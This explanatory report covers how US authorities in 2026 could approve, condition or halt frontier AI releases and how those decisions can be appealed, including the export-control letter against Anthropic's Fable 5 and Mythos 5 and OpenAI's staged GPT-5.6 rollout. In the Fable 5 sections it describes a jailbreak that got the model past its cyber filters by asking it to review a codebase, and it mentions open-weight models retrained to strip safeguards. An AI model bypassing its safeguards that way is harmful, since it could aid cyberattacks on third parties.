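# Who can approve, condition or halt the release of a frontier AI model, and how those decisions can be appealed

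## Release decisions, the bodies that take them and how they can be appealed

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability. Its developer releases it by making it available outside the company, whether to selected partners, to customers through a paid service, or to everyone as downloadable weights (the billions of numbers that make up a model). Developers have mostly decided alone whether to release their models, but in 2026 the US government began to take part in these decisions. On June 12, a Commerce Department letter led the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models worldwide within hours. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the letter "standardless".

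The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation saw that episode and the administration's request that OpenAI hold back GPT-5.6 as a de facto licensing scheme. California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws, but the group pointed out that no law requires developers to make their safety practices adequate to the risk. American officials had halted a model before any statute defined how safe a model has to be.

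### Four decisions

An ordinary release makes a model available to outsiders without special limits. Meta released its Llama models this way, and anyone can download and modify them, according to Lawfare. A conditional release restricts who can use the model or what they can use it for, or requires certain safeguards. For example, a developer might offer a model that is very good at finding software flaws only to security firms whose identity it has checked.

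A remediation order is a binding instruction to fix a named defect. For example, a regulator that learns of a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards, could give the developer ten days to fix it and decide whether the service can keep running in the meantime. A pause is a temporary halt to development, release or use, such as the delay the administration requested from OpenAI.

Officials can take these decisions after a model is released, or the law can forbid release until a public body approves it. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) call the second approach approval regulation, under which a company must show through testing and analysis that its model is safe before it may put it on the market. They consider requiring approval for training a model, publishing its weights, and offering access through an online interface. A single licence could cover all three stages, or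 each could need its own.

### Hosted models and downloaded weights

A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls. The developer can update, restrict or withdraw it, and can see who is using it for what (Hadley, *Guardrails Under Test*, 2026). The developer loses all of this control on the day it publishes an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. People copy the file, run it on their own machines and pass it on, and nobody can recall the copies.

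*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight models, warns that users can retrain these models to get around the built-in safeguards. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the Centre for Future Generations counted thousands of versions on the model-sharing site Hugging Face with their guardrails deliberately removed. It noted that the decision to publish a model rests solely on the developer's judgment, with no shared standards.

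A regulator who wrongly approves a hosted model can order it offline a week later, though any harm already done remains. Once a model's weights are published, the regulator has no useful order left to make. The decision that matters for open weights therefore comes before publication, which is why the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) places so much emphasis on audits that give testers full access to a model before the developer decides whether to release it.

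### Who decides, and on what authority

By default, a company's executives and board decide whether to release a model, under corporate law and the company's charter. The charter can give a safety committee a veto, but the people bound by such a rule can usually change it. Americans for Responsible Innovation reported that developers had backslid on their safety commitments over the past year.

An executive agency is a department or bureau under a president or minister. In the United States, such an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress grants it power, according to the Supreme Court, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025). Under the major questions doctrine, courts also require clear authorization from Congress for agency action on questions of great economic and political significance.

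Mark and Scher concluded in September 2025 that no existing agency had the authority to restrict frontier models in general. The National Institute of Standards and Technology sets voluntary standards and cannot punish anyone for ignoring them. The Defense Production Act of 1950 is meant to secure supplies for national defense, and they thought it was a poor basis for keeping a product off the market. Nine months later the Commerce Department acted anyway, most likely under export-control law, which Rozenshtein found a plausible basis on its face. This is consistent with Mark and Scher's conclusion, which was about a general approval regime, but it means that officials with a narrower power can act before such a regime exists.

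An independent commission has several members, usually with fixed terms, whom the head of government can dismiss only for cause. People who fear political interference therefore have reason to want one for AI. In the United States, that design has lost most of its value. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The reasoning covers bodies that exercise executive power. The Court counted issuing binding regulations, adjudicating cases in-house and suing in the government's name as executive power, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The reasoning would almost certainly cover a commission that licensed AI models.

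On the same day, the Court kept the protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's distinct history. No AI regulator could claim a similar history. Congress could still require a quorum, or a supermajority that needs a vote from the minority party. Either rule would make it harder for one party to control the commission, but would also slow the commission down, possibly so much that it couldn't act.

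A private assessor tests models and reports the results, and a law can make release depend on them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that either a government agency or private organizations authorized and inspected by the government should evaluate models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing a developer's proposal for federal rules, found that the assessor institutions, and the measurement methods and risk thresholds they would apply, had mostly yet to be built.

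Courts and legislatures can also make release decisions. A court acts only when someone brings a case, but it can then order a company to stop a release or an official to lift a halt. A legislature can forbid or permit a whole class of models, usually after years of debate.

The source of the authority matters as much as who decides, because it determines how quickly a decision can be made and how far it reaches. A statute can order something directly or let an agency fill in the details by regulation. Regulation is slow because, according to Mark and Scher, White House review of a significant draft rule can take up to 90 days, public comment another 30 to 60, and review of the final text 90 more. Emergency and national-security powers avoid these delays. For example, the Commerce Department can use an is-informed letter to require one company to get an export licence immediately, without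 making a rule.

As a customer, the government can use its procurement power to refuse to buy a model or to write conditions into its contracts, but everyone else remains free to use the model. A corporate charter binds the company that adopted it, and a court order binds the parties to the case.

### The steps of an appeal

A developer that loses can ask the same official to reconsider, which is quick and suits disputes over plain factual mistakes much better than disputes over judgment. The next step is a hearing before someone else, perhaps a superior or an administrative judge inside the agency. The developer can then seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether the decision was lawful. Beyond the courts, the legislature can change the law or cancel the decision. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress,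 would apply most of this sequence to emergency orders, with an expedited hearing, then review by a federal district court in Washington, then an appeals court.

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets the default rules for challenging federal agencies' decisions. Under the section reproduced in OpenJurist's *5 USC 704*, a company can go to court without first asking the agency to reconsider. It has to appeal within the agency first only if a statute requires it, or if the agency's own rules require it and suspend the decision during the appeal.

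The company does need a final agency action. *Defining Final Agency Action for APA and CRA Review* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) sets out the Supreme Court's two-part test. The action must complete the agency's decision-making, so a draft or tentative view does not count. It must also settle rights or obligations, or have legal consequences. A written order to take a model offline easily meets this test. A phone call in which an official asks a company to wait a few weeks may not, since the company is legally free to refuse.

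Some judges consider practical effect rather than form, and have treated an agency's findings as final when its next step was obvious. It is unclear how far that reasoning protects a developer that gives in to an informal request. The president's own acts fall outside the APA, but a challenger can often sue the agency that carries them out.

Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can nullify an agency rule by passing a resolution in both houses. Because the president must sign the resolution, the Act is a weak check on a sitting president's own policy. The Act deals with rules, so it probably would not apply to an order addressed to a single developer, and Congress would have to pass an ordinary law to override that order.

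### Burden of proof, stays and standards of review

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, as evidence about a new model's dangers often is. Under approval regulation, the developer bears the burden, so the model is not released if doubt remains. Under the FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure, the official would have to justify the order, so inconclusive evidence would not be enough to restrict the model. Mark and Scher note that if courts treat the release of a model as a form of speech, the Constitution may require a licensing scheme to place the burden of justifying a refusal on the government.

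A stay suspends an order during a challenge to it. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court stayed an air-pollution rule because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to answer a significant public comment, and so would probably lose. For a hosted model, a stay can matter more than the final judgment, because new models supersede old ones within months and a developer that wins after a year offline gains very little. With open weights, the danger is that a judge who stays a ban on publication in effect decides the case, because the developer can publish that afternoon.

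An agency can also withdraw its order before judgment. Courts dismiss cases as moot when no live dispute remains, and the Congressional Research Service reports that some appeals courts do so more readily when a government body, rather than a private party, has ended the conduct at issue. Courts may therefore never rule on whether a short halt was legal.

If the case does go forward, much depends on how closely the judge reviews the agency's decision. Suppose an agency halts a model because the agency's tests show that the model's filters let through working attack code, but the developer's tests show that they do not. In a fresh decision on the merits, called *de novo* review, the judge would weigh both sets of tests and decide whether the filters work. Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, the usual American standard for an agency's factual findings and policy choices, the judge would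 decide only whether the agency examined the relevant data and connected it sensibly to its choice.

The agency loses if it ignored an important aspect of the problem, relied on factors Congress did not intend, or gave an explanation that contradicts the agency's own evidence. A judge cannot rule against it just because he or she would have read the tests differently, and judges tend to defer most on scientific predictions. They normally consider only the record the agency had and the reasons it gave at the time. If a developer wins on this ground, the agency may issue the same order again with a better explanation.

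When an agency makes a decision on the record after a trial-like hearing, the decision must rest on "substantial evidence", which the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA)* (2024) describes as more than a scintilla. But since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, judges decide for themselves what a statute means and give the agency's reading only as much weight as its reasoning merits. A developer will therefore often have a better chance on appeal by arguing that the agency lacked the legal power to make the decision than by arguing that it misjudged the model.

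### Arbitrary halts and captured approvals

All of these appeal procedures work best for a company whose release an official has stopped. If an official halts a release without good reason or to punish a disfavoured firm, the developer has an obvious injury and a strong motive to sue. Much of the American debate is about the danger of such arbitrary halts. Amodei wanted any power to block a model to include protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The libertarian Cato Institute, which also objects to drug-style pre-approval, complained that the White House's ad hoc approach lacked even the due process and predictability that drug companies get. The Center for American Progress, on the left, asked for mandatory disclosures, access to courts and congressional overrides whenever officials try to restrict a model.

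None of those protections would apply if a captured regulator approved a dangerous model, because an approval restricts nobody. A captured regulator is one that serves the industry it oversees, or a political patron, instead of the public. The developer would be content with the approval, so only outsiders would have reason to object.

Outsiders who challenge a decision in court must have standing, which means they must show a concrete injury that the decision caused and that a court could redress. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court held that opponents of abortion lacked standing to challenge the Food and Drug Administration's looser rules for the drug mifepristone, because they neither prescribed nor used it. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's summary, *Supreme Court Decides Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024),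 a plaintiff who challenges the regulation of others must show that third parties will predictably react in ways that injure the plaintiff. A citizen who fears that criminals will misuse a badly tested model would struggle to show this, while a hospital that criminals had already used the model to attack might succeed, but too late to prevent the harm.

Outsiders have even less recourse if the regulator does nothing. American courts presume that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. They can order an agency to take a specific step that a statute requires, but they cannot tell it what to conclude. Remedies for regulatory capture therefore have to come mostly from the design of the system, such as published reasons, a statutory right for outsiders to complain, or rules that the industry did not write. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for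 Responsible Innovation, lists rules not written by the industry first among its minimum requirements.

Capture can also produce rules that are too strict. Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing tough regulation to lock in its own dominance. Smaller rivals shut out by such rules would at least have an injury on which to base a lawsuit.

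### Five questions for comparing release powers

The same five questions apply to a ministry, a court or a committee of a company's board:

1. Who decides, and who can dismiss or overrule that person or body?
2. On what finding: what must the decider conclude about the model, and who has to prove it?
3. Under what law, or under what contract or charter?
4. What can the decider order, and does the order take effect before or after a hearing?
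5. How can the developer, or anyone else, get the decision reviewed, and does the order stay in force meanwhile?

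## The export-control order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners, who use it to find and patch flaws in their own software under the Project Glasswing program. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with filters meant to block requests that could help a cyberattack. Three days later, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from both models, and by that night both were offline for all users.

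### From Amazon's report to the restoration

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable 5's filters within days of the launch and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the jailbreak on June 11 during a White House call about another subject, and that officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On June 12, they write, the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline.

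The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to export either model or to give foreign nationals, including its own employees, access to it anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

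American users could lawfully have kept their access, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone by 10 p.m. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that officials knew this would happen and wanted to block the models for Americans too. The demand earlier that day to fix or withdraw the models supports that reading.

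On June 26, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick allowed a conditional release of Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which lifted the licence requirement for organizations on an attached list and for the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. The list had more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and the controls on Fable 5 stayed in force. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but returned first, probably because officials could name everyone who would have it.

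Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company restored access on July 1. Accounts of the episode give both 18 and 19 days because the controls lasted 18 days but the public went without Fable 5 for 19. The first and second letters are dated two weeks apart, although the law firm Mayer Brown put them one week apart.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

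Officials said the model had a grave flaw that Anthropic refused to fix. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, wrote that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", as Rozenshtein reported. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused.

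In its June 12 statement, Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow. It said the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and that the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It also said the government had given it only verbal evidence. By June 30, Anthropic had acknowledged that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which makes the jailbreak look somewhat more serious than the first statement did.

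But by then Anthropic had tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report can repeat the tests. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed a letter supporting its position, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The comparison shows that the outputs Amazon recorded were unremarkable, but it can't rule out that the same technique would have produced something worse from Fable 5 on another occasion. Anthropic replied that the technique unlocked only one borderline behaviour, among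 the probably harmless requests that its filters block as a safety margin.

The government has offered much less. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. When members asked whether BIS had done that analysis itself, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's model-testing unit, S&P Global (2026) reported. The order had been issued because of weakness in the old safeguards, but according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

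Some officials may have had a different worry. One told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security. No fix by Anthropic could have met that condition. According to Herrera and Nolan, The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved a list of 111 organizations for Mythos access. Anthropic had added about 50 more, and officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before the launch and approved its release.

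Whether Anthropic refused to fix the flaw depends on what officials wanted. According to press accounts, they insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no developer can currently build. Anthropic eventually delivered a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. The work took under three weeks, and the models stayed offline for most users throughout. Officials could have required the same repair through a remediation order with a three-week deadline.

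### How the letter worked

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the main statute behind American controls on "dual-use" exports, meaning civilian products that also have military uses. BIS applies it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which the Act defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. A control list sorts items into numbered categories, and an item's category helps determine whether exporting it requires a licence.

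The deemed-export rule treats releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an Indian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco reads controlled source code, the law treats the code as exported to India. Green-card holders don't count as foreign persons. Because of this rule, an export order could apply inside Anthropic's own offices.

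The control list had no category for Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have added one for model weights, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Commerce instead sent an is-informed letter, which is faster than writing a new rule and binds only the company that receives it.

According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), BIS has sent these letters fairly regularly to American chip companies, usually about sales to particular customers in China, and does not publish them. Nvidia received one in 2025. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler testified that an is-informed letter does not need their formal sign-off and that the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 letter had no interagency review.

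Lutnick cited two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examined. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of ECRA, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military-intelligence service. Lutnick named this risk in the letter but gave no facts to support it.

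Mayer Brown thought that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding some factual basis. The letter's geographic scope is harder to defend, because it covered every foreign national, while section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela. The government could argue that a Chinese agent can open an account from anywhere. That would be a good reason to check who the customers are, but a weak one for shutting out Anthropic's own Canadian or British engineers, some of whom the company might have needed to repair the filter.

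Under the other provision, ECRA sets an interagency and public notice process for identifying an emerging technology. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process and, if not, on what basis he had bypassed it. They also asked what evidence he had of military-intelligence use and what Anthropic would have to do to get the requirement lifted.

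### Weights, outputs and remote use

Even a properly issued licence requirement applies only to exports, so lawyers asked what, if anything, Anthropic was exporting when someone in Toronto typed a question into Fable 5.

The weights are the easiest to fit into the law because they are the model itself, stored as a file, and giving that file to a foreigner looks like an ordinary transfer of technology. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, which stay on servers while customers send questions and get answers. A control on weights would apply only to foreign employees who work with them directly. Rozenshtein warned that it could keep out researchers needed to fix the problem and, over time, cause American laboratories to lose the foreign talent they depend on.

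The argument that the model's dangerous outputs are the export has some force, but it fits the order less well. If a model writes working attack code for a user abroad, that text might be "information necessary" for developing or using a controlled cyber tool, and the user has plainly received it. A single answer would then be an export, even if the model itself was not transferred. But Lutnick's letter doesn't follow that theory. It imposes the licence requirement on the two models by name, and Mayer Brown noted that it does not identify any controlled item that they are necessary to develop or use. Most requests to a model also have nothing to do with cyberattacks. To ban all access because of some outputs, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those outputs, so the legal question again depends on the disputed jailbreak.

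Remote use is the only one of these objects broad enough to cover what the letter did, but it has the least support in law. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS told companies that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing about the technology itself.

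Commerce's best reply may be that access allows distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, access starts to look like a slow transfer of the model.

The regulations already deal with a similar problem in a way that weakens Commerce's case. Programmers write software as source code, which people can read, and computers run it as object code, which people mostly can't. The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to something like the source. As Harvard Law Review argued, if the rule disregards the chance of reverse engineering, Commerce has little ground for treating the chance of distillation differently.

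Export controls traditionally don't apply to foreigners' use of American software over the internet, so a foreign customer can benefit from controlled technology without anything crossing a border. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring such access under export control. Mayer Brown took the bill as a legislative judgment that BIS lacked this power. In his letter, Lutnick assumes BIS already has it. A bill that has passed one chamber isn't law, and Commerce could say that it merely spells out an existing power. That argument would be difficult to win because three of the bureau's own opinions support the opposite view.

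Anthropic had a possible defence in the regulations' exemption for widely disseminated software. This defence may be weaker than it sounds because the company gave users access to Fable 5 but kept the software itself, a fact that also weakens Commerce's case on remote use.

Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Rozenshtein, who wrote before the text of the letter was public, found the framework plausible but doubted that remote use counts as an export. The case against treating remote use as an export is stronger. Commerce had a reasonable claim to control the weights and perhaps some outputs, but it used that claim to shut down a service.

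### What Anthropic could have appealed

A company with arguments this strong would normally take them to court under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), but export control is one of the few areas where it mostly can't. *50 U.S.C. § 4821* exempts functions under the Export Control Reform Act from the APA's rules on public comment, hearings and judicial review. Its exceptions concern penalty proceedings, not licence requirements.

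The exemption removes arbitrary-and-capricious review, under which a court could have made Commerce explain its decision. Anthropic could not have asked a judge under that standard whether officials had considered that a much weaker model produces the same exploit code. The exemption is older than ECRA. ACUS, the federal body that studies administrative procedure, described the same exemption under the previous export statute and called licensing decisions "final and unreviewable".

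Anyone "directly and adversely affected" by an administrative action of the Bureau of Industry and Security can appeal to the Commerce Department's under secretary under the bureau's *Part 756*. The appeal must include a full written statement and arrive within 45 days of the date on the notice, which for the June 12 letter meant July 27. The department can hold an informal hearing. The order remains in effect during the appeal unless the under secretary grants a stay.

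The under secretary is Kessler, who runs the bureau that imposed the controls and later defended them before Congress. He also works for Lutnick, who signed the letter. Such an appeal could correct a mistake that the department was willing to admit, but it offers little to a company that believes the secretary acted out of hostility or that disagrees with him about how dangerous a jailbreak is.

Some claims can still be brought outside the Administrative Procedure Act. A challenger can argue that an agency acted entirely beyond its statutory powers, but the Supreme Court allows this argument only in narrow circumstances. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), it required that the agency's action conflict with a specific prohibition in a statute. A judge could therefore find Commerce's reading of "export" very strained and still dismiss the case.

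Constitutional claims also remain available, because section 4821 does not mention them and courts expect Congress to speak clearly before it bars them. Anthropic could have brought a First Amendment claim based on earlier decisions that treat published computer code as protected speech, though a court would first have to extend those decisions to a paid service. It could also have argued that the Fifth Amendment entitled it to notice and a hearing. Courts usually let officials act first in a real emergency if a prompt hearing follows, so much would have depended on whether an appeal to Kessler counted as an adequate hearing.

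A retaliation claim might have been the strongest, because it doesn't depend on whether a model counts as speech. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over limits on military use of its models. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to put similar controls on models with comparable cyber abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The government would have answered that Amazon's report was reason enough for the order by itself.

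Anthropic brought none of these claims. It negotiated instead of going to court, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, and neither of its public statements mentions an appeal to the under secretary. It had reason to negotiate, since it had filed to sell shares to the public, its competitors' models were still on sale, and its technical staff were meeting officials almost every day. Fable 5 was back online before the deadline for filing an internal appeal.

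Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued in federal court in Washington on June 23, asking a judge to vacate the order and calling the harm to its business "existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Losing a product it had a contractual right to use is the kind of concrete injury that gives an outsider standing.

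Legion argued that the order exceeded both ECRA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a sanctions law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The sanctions law expressly bans restrictions on "informational materials", the sort of specific prohibition a challenger needs, but Lutnick had not relied on that law. He withdrew the controls a week after Legion filed, which left the court with no order to vacate and gave the government a good argument that the case was moot.

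### The terms of the settlement

Lutnick's June 30 letter ended the controls in return for promises from Anthropic. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic promised to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's own announcement specifies that, for models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards, along with computing power and staff for joint research.

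In its letter, Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane pointed out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and promises no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic's customers, who had lost access to a product for 19 days, got no protection.

The June 12 letter concerned two models, but the settlement's promises cover models that Anthropic has not built yet. An executive order signed ten days before the letter had set up voluntary government testing before release and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. When a congressman asked Kessler in July how he could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they stay out.

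By September, Lutnick was telling an interviewer that the administration trusted Anthropic. "They've done what we asked," he said, in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

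## White House review before release: Executive Order 14409 and GPT-5.6

The public had already had Fable 5 for three days when the Commerce Department moved against it. Ten days before the Commerce letter, President Trump had signed an order meant to involve officials earlier. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is three pages long and mostly about defending computer systems against AI-assisted hacking, but Section 3 covers the release of models.

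Government testing of unreleased models predated the order. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major models before and after release. Axios reported in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) that in May the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The order added a formal designation, a review period and a government role in choosing a model's first users.

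### Designation, access and trusted partners

The order gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to build a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, decides whether a model qualifies. The director must consult the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, who both work in the White House, and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

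Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company could learn that its model is covered without learning what score would have exempted it. The benchmark measures only what a model can do. Section 3 does not require anyone to judge whether the developer's safeguards work, which was the main dispute over Fable 5. It also leaves out dangers other than hacking, such as help with biological weapons.

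Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development would be covered. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model before the public does. A bank or a water utility, for example, could use it to find and patch flaws in its own systems before attackers have the same tool.

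Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and that the order sets no limit on how long they can have it to themselves. In principle, the government and a developer could agree never to release a model to the public. Many news reports had wrongly described the 30 days as a review before public release. Officials originally planned 90 days, and press reports said the cut to 30 calmed the industry.

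The order has no procedure for handling a bad review result. Section 3 names no finding that would justify holding a model back and gives no official the power to do so. Under the order's text, a developer could release a model on day 31 even if it had alarmed every reviewer.

### What the disclaimers do

Section 3(c) provides that section 3 does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It does not stop an agency from using licensing power it has from another source, and section 5(a) preserves the authority departments already have by law. The Commerce Department could therefore impose a licence requirement on Anthropic ten days later without violating the order. Since the order, White House officials have cited section 3(c) as proof that the government does not license AI, but the clause limits only section 3.

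The president gave up little by including the clause. As Just Security pointed out, the order invokes no statute, and courts would quickly have blocked a mandatory permit without a plausible statutory basis.

Under Section 5(c), a standard disclaimer in executive orders, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government or its officials. If the NSA director designated a model without consulting anyone, or officials kept their access for 50 days instead of 30, the developer could complain but couldn't sue for a breach of the order. It would keep any rights it has under the Constitution, a statute or a contract. For example, if the government signed a nondisclosure agreement before getting a model and then leaked the model, the developer might be able to sue over the agreement.

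### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had its next model, GPT-5.6, ready in June, more than a month before the framework was due. On June 24, its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose letter had taken Anthropic's models offline twelve days earlier. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6, a source told Axios (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners.

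Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch. But an official had told Axios that the administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release of its model, so this may only have been the first time a company agreed.

The source said that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) gives the comparison some support. On ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, Sol, the top version of the model, was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. But OpenAI placed Sol below the "Critical" cyber level in its safety rules. In OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

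OpenAI had planned an open launch for June 26. Instead it began a limited preview for around 20 companies, and accounts differ on who chose them. OpenAI said it had told the government who the participants were. Axios, in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), reported that the government had approved them, and Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, wrote that the government had to clear customers first. Altman told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information, as quoted by McNeal (2026) in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*.

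Whether OpenAI or officials decided who got the model depends on whether officials could strike names from the list OpenAI sent them. Altman's message to staff is probably a better guide to this than the public statement, because he was explaining to his own employees how the launch would work, while the public statement had to be acceptable to the officials OpenAI was still negotiating with.

The preview lasted 13 days. The Commerce Department's testing unit, CAISI, ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Altman later described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Fortune reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

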